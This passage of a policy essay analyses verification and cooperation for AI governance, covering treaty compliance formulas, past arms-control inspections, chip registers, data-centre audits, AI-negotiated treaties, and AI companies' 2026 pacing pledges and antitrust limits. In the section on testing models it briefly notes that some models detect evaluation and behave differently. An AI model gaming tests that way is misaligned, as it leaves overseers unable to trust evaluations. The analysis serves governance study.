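More valuable cooperation can make up for slower detection. A deal worth 1.05 points a month would survive a four-month delay in detection, but with a twelve-month delay it would have to be worth more than 5. Rapid AI progress makes compliance harder by raising the gain from cheating. If each month of secret training gained 6 points instead of 2, the rival would have to detect it within a month for the deal to hold.

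The formula also assumes that the rival can still respond once it finds out about the cheating. Suppose that three months of cheating gives a state a small chance of building AI so powerful that its rival can't respond, and that such a victory would be worth 100 points at that moment. A 2.4% chance is then enough to make cheating worthwhile. Leaders who wrongly believe that the first state to build such a system will win everything have the same reason to cheat.

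### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that closer inspection would work if it were safe. In their model, one state may arm while another watches. If the watching state could see everything immediately, a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. A cheater would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, because its rival would respond just as quickly. Until it cheated, both states would save the cost of an arms race.

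This argument holds for AI only if complying doesn't slow a state's response to cheating. A state that had dispersed its researchers and let its data centres stand idle might need months to restart, and a cheater could win in that time.

Inspection is also rarely safe, because of the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose inspections must catch at least 70% of violations to deter cheating, but any that could catch more than 50% would endanger the host. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

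Coe and Vaynman think the security risk of inspections contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. The United States was encouraging coups at the time, and the CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

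Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it couldn't let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

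The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off is therefore important, but it may not have caused all of that spending, because leaders also refused deals in the hope of staying ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that even those leaders should have preferred to stay ahead more cheaply. Hostility alone doesn't rule out a deal either. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones.

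### What past treaties counted

Arms control has worked best for large objects that take years to build and don't resemble anything civilian.

| Agreement | What states counted | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (1922, 1930) | Large warships, their tonnage and their guns | Spies and newspapers |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
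| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing | No inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared weapons and certain chemical plants | International inspectors |
| New START (2010) | Deployed nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

Shipyards built battleships in the open, so spies could keep count and rivals had time to respond. Britain was glad to avoid inspections, which might have revealed how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. The 1922 naval treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed to build cruisers until the 1930 treaty limited those too.

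The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful purpose. But vaccine makers need some of the same germs and equipment, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

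Chemical weapons also share ingredients with civilian products, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Before they enter a sensitive room, the host may cover equipment and switch off computers, as long as it tries to answer their questions some other way. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of weapons they had declared. Inspectors could do less about weapons that members hid. Syria joined in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes, and later attacked its own people with chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

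New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. When inspectors chose a missile to check, the hosts showed them its open nose with a cover over each warhead, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

This ingenuity didn't save the treaty. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin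 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Satellites can still count missile silos, but without inspections neither side can easily check how many warheads each missile carries. The United States and Russia knew how to verify a limit and still let it lapse, so a verification system for AI would also need governments that wanted to use it.

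### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines early attempts to control nuclear weapons, including the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. It also lists ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Dafoe later condensed the list to six differences, five of which clearly make AI harder to control.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
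|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Dangerous uses are easier to separate from beneficial ones | The same system may do both |
| Civilian value | Limited | Very large |
| Spread | A few countries have the key materials and skills | Many companies and countries have them |
| Visibility of the danger | Easier to understand | More subtle and more open to dispute |
| Verification and control | Rivals can detect tests and restrict nuclear fuel | Software is hard to observe, and chips have many civilian uses |
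| Value of getting further ahead | Small once a country can retaliate after any attack | May stay large |

Weapons are particularly hard to limit when the same technology has valuable civilian uses. The powers that failed to limit tanks and aircraft between the wars could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Coe and Vaynman point out that violations would have been easy to spot, because nobody would have had to tell a tank factory from a tractor factory. But every country would have lost its tractors. A cap on all large AI training would also make violations easier to spot, but it would limit civilian uses too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this as a general dilemma: states want to limit a weapon without limiting its valuable civilian counterparts.

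The last row of the table matters most for the compliance formula, because if a lead in AI always brings a further advantage, the gain from cheating never falls. But the contrast with nuclear weapons may be weaker than Dafoe suggests. Dafoe cites China's decision to keep fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades as evidence that extra warheads add little, but by 2025, outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 600.

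The danger of AI could also quickly become more visible. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced people of the need for nuclear control in a way that no theory could, and a serious AI accident might do the same. Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences that make control more feasible for AI. Today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, and their interests are less completely opposed.

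*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* makes a more pessimistic argument. It finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from substitutes, and ozone was much easier to agree on than national security. If AI turns out to be decisive in war, it will have no substitute. A limit on the most dangerous systems would be easier to accept if weaker AI could provide most of the same military and economic benefits.

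### Counting chips, inspecting data centres and testing models

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full text of an example treaty, which would be phased in gradually and includes several ways to find and monitor existing AI chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. This would be useful even to governments that oppose a halt now, because it would keep the option open.

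A chip register would record each chip when it left the factory and every time it changed hands. Inspectors could then check serial numbers, or a trusted computer could check a chip's rough location remotely. The computer would send the chip a message, and the chip would send back a signature that no other chip can produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the computer.

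Finding the chips that companies have already sold would be harder. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A register that started with an error this large could miss enough chips for a secret project.

How much a secret project could do depends on how many chips it had. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, running at 40% of its full speed.

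| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to finish the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

A satellite would probably spot the cooling equipment and power lines of a 140-megawatt data centre, but might easily miss a 1.4-megawatt site with 1,000 chips. Counting chips therefore can't rule out cheating, but it can slow cheating down, which gives rivals time to detect it. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years 1,000 hidden chips could train it in one year instead of eight.

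A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are doing, but an inspector in the data centre could find out more. In one scheme, the developer saves copies of its model during training and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each, which commits the developer to that copy without revealing it. The inspector later picks a few stretches of the training at random and reruns them on a secure computer to check whether one copy produces the next.

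This can confirm that the declared training happened as described. To look for undeclared training, the inspector compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. Even a small gap matters in a large data centre. If the declared work leaves 3% of a 100,000-chip site's capacity unexplained, the gap equals the output of 3,000 chips, enough to finish the same training run in under three years.

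The trade-off is severe here because a model's files can fit on a portable drive and may be worth billions of dollars. An inspector who stole the files would have the whole model, and one who learned only the building's layout could help sabotage the site. A device like the missile sensor might help by reporting only whether total training had exceeded the limit. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described several kinds of monitoring device, security features inside the chips, and protection for whistleblowers, but noted that many of these technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Barnett and Scher still list monitoring known chips as an open research question.

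Another option is to test finished models. Getting a model to plan a cyberattack proves that it can, but failing to do so is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with better tools or more patience might succeed. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. And evaluators can test only the models they know about, so a developer could submit a harmless model and hide a dangerous one.

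A neutral third party could run both inspections and tests, and tell each government only whether the other had complied. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both governments would have to trust the third party to report violations honestly. They would also have to trust it to keep spies out of its teams, which Iraq's experience gives them good reason to doubt.

Barnett and Scher also discuss a world without any agreement, where states slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Each state would still need to know how far its rivals had got. Security at AI projects would therefore have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. That balance is difficult to strike, and a state that misread a rival's progress might start a war.

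### What governments have agreed to

So far neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit that any of these methods could check. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, and later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing or timing the development of the most capable AI. The two governments have discussed safety but have not agreed to slow down.

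President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When they met again in Washington in September, Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). They agreed to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents, which CBS News calls a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel could keep either side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

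In Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This sounds much broader than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

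Any agreement on pacing would have to deal with the gap between the two countries. Equal limits might let the country behind catch up, while a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage. The naval treaties faced the same problem. Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed, came to resent the ratio, and left the system in 1936.

A wider group of governments has made some progress on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person selecting each one. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding.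 The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Even binding rules would be hard to verify. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the requirement. Armies would also be under pressure to remove it. Dafoe quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who wrote in 2018 that even the Pentagon's supporters of human control concede that such control is impossible when a weapon must respond instantly.

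### AI as negotiator and enforcer

AI might also make agreements easier to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that rivals could send AI delegates to negotiate for them. The delegates would share their governments' secrets with each other, produce a deal, and then forget everything else.

Suppose two states are deciding which military bases to open to inspectors, and each has three that it can't open. If a state named its three to the other side's diplomats, they would learn where to spy. Two AI delegates could instead compare the lists inside a sealed computer and produce a plan that avoided all six bases but covered enough of the others.

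The plan itself would reveal some information, because each state could see which bases it left out. A state could also lie to the delegates by listing a base where it intended to cheat. Forgetting protects a secret but doesn't give anyone a reason to tell the truth, so the delegates would need evidence they could check. Both states would also have to trust that nobody had built a hidden way to copy the secrets out of the computer. But inspecting one computer should be easier than inspecting a whole country, so the idea could help if the hardware were simple enough for both sides to examine.

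MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine "treaty bots" that enforce a deal automatically, and automated armies that both sides have verifiably programmed to obey the deal. Automatic enforcement could make detection almost immediate and punishment certain. Under the compliance formula, a cheater in the original example would gain 2 points and lose 9 if automatic enforcement cut the time to detection to one month.

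False alarms are a serious danger, however. If a monitor wrongly reported a violation in 1% of months, and each report automatically ended the deal, the deal would have a 45% chance of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheated. Building in a delay so that diplomats could call about a strange reading before responding would reduce the risk, but it would also give real cheaters more time.

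An automated treaty might also cause lock-in by lasting too long. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that two countries could set one up to continue indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. An expiry date would prevent this, though the end of New START shows the risk of relying on governments to renew an agreement.

### Values that are hard to count

A cap on chips could protect many values by slowing the competition that erodes them. States might also want to promise each other to protect a particular value, such as privacy, so that none gains an advantage by abandoning it. Those promises are much harder to verify than a cap on chips.

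Suppose two states agree not to use AI to build profiles of their citizens. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a state can use the same data centre to translate documents and to profile citizens, and copying a database leaves the original unchanged. To rule out profiling, foreign inspectors might have to read the private records that the agreement was meant to protect.

Equality is easier to measure, since governments already publish figures on income and wealth. But the figures arrive late, and many things affect them. If the gap between rich and poor widened, a rival couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a broken promise or a recession.

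Human control is even harder to verify. An army could show that an officer had approved every air strike its AI recommended. If the officer approved 600 in an eight-hour shift, that would leave 48 seconds for each, which suggests very little thought. But as with the lenders' reviewers, a lighter caseload wouldn't prove that officers were thinking. How often they overruled the AI wouldn't prove it either, because a low number could mean that they were careless or that the AI was usually right. To judge whether officers had really made the decisions, a rival would need to see the intelligence behind each strike, which no army is likely to share.

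## Agreements among AI companies, and competition law

Companies can agree to limit competition among themselves without waiting for a law or a treaty. The two lenders, for example, could quickly agree to keep their reviewers, and they know better than any legislator what those reviewers cost and what mistakes they catch. But either lender could break the agreement, and a court might object to it because agreements not to compete often harm customers.

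### What a company can promise

The simplest commitment is a one-sided promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do. Under the lenders' original payoffs, a lender loses by keeping its reviewers when its rival has none, because it gets 1 point instead of 2. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such promises can still raise standards at other companies through a "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

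Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. But publishing a policy takes little effort, and rivals have less reason to copy a promise that would slow them down.

A company can also promise to hold back if its rivals do. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a recent Anthropic essay: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that makes this promise loses nothing if the others refuse. But if every company makes it, they can all keep it without slowing down, because each can wait for the others to stop first.

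A pledge that takes effect only once enough companies have signed protects each signatory from holding back alone. Suppose there are five companies, and one that holds back loses 1 point but reduces risk for all five, including itself, by 0.4 points each. A company that holds back alone has a net loss of 0.6 points, while each gains 1 if all five do it. A pledge that takes effect at three signatures is safe to sign, since the three would gain 0.2 each. But the two companies outside it would gain 1.2 each, so they have no reason to join.

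Requiring all five companies to sign would prevent free riding, because a company that refused would block the agreement and lose its own benefit from it. But it would also let the company that cared least about the risk veto the agreement. The 1905 draft treaty on matches had the same weakness, because it depended on Japan joining.

These promises do little unless someone can check that companies keep them. Companies can therefore set up a shared body that inspects its members and publicly names or expels those that break their promises.

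### When keeping a promise makes sense

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust. Let p be the probability, in a company's view, that its rival will keep a promise. The company gets a if both keep it, b if it alone does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Keeping the promise makes sense if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

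With the lenders' original payoffs (a = 3, b = 1, c = 4, d = 2), no amount of trust is enough to justify keeping the reviewers. But if lost customers cut c to 2.5, as in the earlier variant, a lender should keep its reviewers if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will. Each of the other four factors changes the payoffs in a way that lowers the trust required.

| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed | How it might come about in AI |
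|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger gain if both cooperate | a rises from 3 to 3.5 | 50% | Companies split the cost of safety research |
| Smaller loss if the rival cheats | b rises from 1 to 1.5 | 50% | Inspectors expose cheating within days |
| Smaller gain from cheating | c falls from 2.5 to 2 | 50% | Big customers avoid companies that cheat |
| Bigger loss if neither cooperates | d falls from 2 to 1.5 | 50% | An accident would bring harsh rules for everyone |

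The four changes have equal effects only because of the numbers in this example. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that this protection would weaken if a sudden advance could put one company years ahead, since its rivals might never be able to retaliate.

### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared public anger and new laws, and in 1988 their trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to join it, and its codes covered matters such as pollution, emergency planning and transport. In its early years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

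Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 paper, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences in size and type of business, they found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to improve.

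Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants that belonged to non-members. They estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to follow the advice on accidents, even though nobody enforced it. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets on the news, while slow pollution mainly harms neighbours who may never find out.

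Nuclear operators set up a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Every American operator joined the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives but not to the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

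Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. It's hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare.

Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that INPO needed the government's help. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and by the spring of 1988 the owner's chairman and president had left.

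Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, perhaps because the regulator can monitor INPO's work and impose real penalties. INPO's job was also easier at first because most nuclear operators were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they couldn't win customers by spending less on safety. Many reactors later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse afterward. That is encouraging, but INPO's inspection system was about twenty years old by then, and AI companies would have to build one while already competing with each other.

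### How the AI companies' promises loosened

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model files from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies that had made such promises, based on public evidence that they were keeping them. The average score was a little over 50%, but only 17% for protecting model files. These scores may be too low, because companies got no credit for good security they didn't disclose.

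At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Most of the leading companies now have written policies of this kind, and several take into account what rivals might do.

| Policy | What would allow the company to do less |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, might justify "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" |
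| Anthropic, October 2024 | If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent precautions, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting the recommended precautions "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |

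Anthropic's first exception to its safety commitments covered something close to a war. A year later, the company widened it to cover a careless competitor, reasoning that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic would add little to the risk by doing the same. It promised to admit publicly how dangerous the situation was and to press the US government to act. Google DeepMind argued that its precautions would protect society only if others took them too. OpenAI pointed out that a reckless rival would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised that before adjusting them it would confirm that the danger had really changed, and that it would announce any adjustment and stay more cautious than the rival.

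These arguments are reasonable for one company but dangerous when every company uses them. Suppose each careless company has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The first creates a 10% risk, the second adds 9 points, and the fifth adds less than 7. Each company after the first can truthfully say that it adds less risk than the one before, but the five together create a 41% risk. OpenAI's policy also requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If OpenAI applied this strictly, it could not make the second company's choice, because 9 points is a meaningful increase.

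In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its precautions weren't ready. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments didn't make sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also cited the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and the lack of government action. It still promises to publish risk reports, which is much less of a burden than stopping training.

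### From the employees' letter to a waiting period

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no company paused. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have achieved little at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach psychologists little about people.

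By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing those tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

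On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction that evening.

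Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman promised to do the same.

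Both companies have started to keep this promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six people from the evaluation group METR now have such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI has agreements with four outside groups but, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

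President Trump opposed the call to slow down, and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies instead of the public. Amodei partly agreed about China, writing that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead.

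On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general), according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

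The companies in the accord now have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Checking that a company has hired an auditor is easy, but it will matter more whether the auditor can find serious problems and what happens if it does. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding, which could give it regulatory backing similar to INPO's.

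On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the development of the most capable models and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the limit on self-improvement would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic is starting with its own 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

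So Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge, but it accepts a wait of only 14 days on its own, while it wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Competition can explain the difference. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If waiting stopped all of a company's progress, the AI of a rival that didn't wait could handle tasks about 8% longer than the company's own AI could after 14 days, and 41% to 67% longer after 60 to 90 days. The rival's actual lead would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

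### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

If several AI companies agreed to pause together, they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by citing their benefits. A joint pause could count as a limit on output, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

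Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the danger, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety levels. Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

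| What companies do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety methods and reports of accidents | Usually low | It can improve products, but could become a cover for swapping business plans |
| Use common safety tests | Usually low | Each company still decides what to release, though tests could be designed to exclude a rival |
| Pause individually under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
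| Each hire the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Significant | One company's failed test stops another's work |
| Sign an agreement to pause together | High | Competitors are jointly limiting output |

The features that make a joint pause credible also make it legally risky. Inspections, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating are evidence of an agreement. A court might also refuse to consider safety as a justification. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

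Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But few companies would want to test this in court. Private parties who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

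Fear of antitrust law may already have limited cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that worry about regulators may be the reason. The companies could also have been protecting trade secrets.

Antitrust authorities have good historical reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They had agreed to share their research on it, which looked responsible but also meant none could embarrass the others by moving faster. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies that agreed on common safety tests could similarly agree, perhaps without saying so, that none would do better than the tests required.

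In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers with more than 90% of the European market to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. Buyers' savings on electricity would outweigh their loss of choice, and the makers still competed on everything else. An agreement among AI companies not to release systems with a particular dangerous ability would resemble this one more closely than an agreement to stop improving AI altogether would.

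### What an exemption would do

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Felstead discusses two laws that it could build on. The first, which covers joint research, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to actual losses, so the $3 billion in damages would fall to $1 billion. This law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could add an exception for short, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. The second law, passed in 2015, protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress could extend the same protection to findings about dangerous AI.

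Antitrust agencies could also publish guidance on which agreements they would tolerate. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

An exemption would also let companies sue a partner that broke a pause agreement. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so if the agreement were unlawful, the other companies would have little recourse. But an exemption would only permit companies to cooperate, so a reckless company could still refuse to sign.

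Some critics doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and favour properly structured safety talks until the US government offers better leadership. ABC News reported that Altman, too, saw no need for OpenAI to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. A company can already hire more safety researchers, give evaluators access or delay its own model without asking its rivals. A broad exemption could also let a few very large companies discuss release dates in private, and customers would have trouble telling whether a delay was for safety or for profit.

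This is a strong argument against a general exemption, but it doesn't solve the problem of agreed delays, which are the most useful step companies could take together and the most exposed to lawsuits. One compromise is to have government officials supervise the agreements. A Cold War law lets the US government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

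Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, but that such a law is unlikely in the near future. Companies obeying it would not be conspiring with their competitors, and the law would also bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement.

### Who gains from common rules

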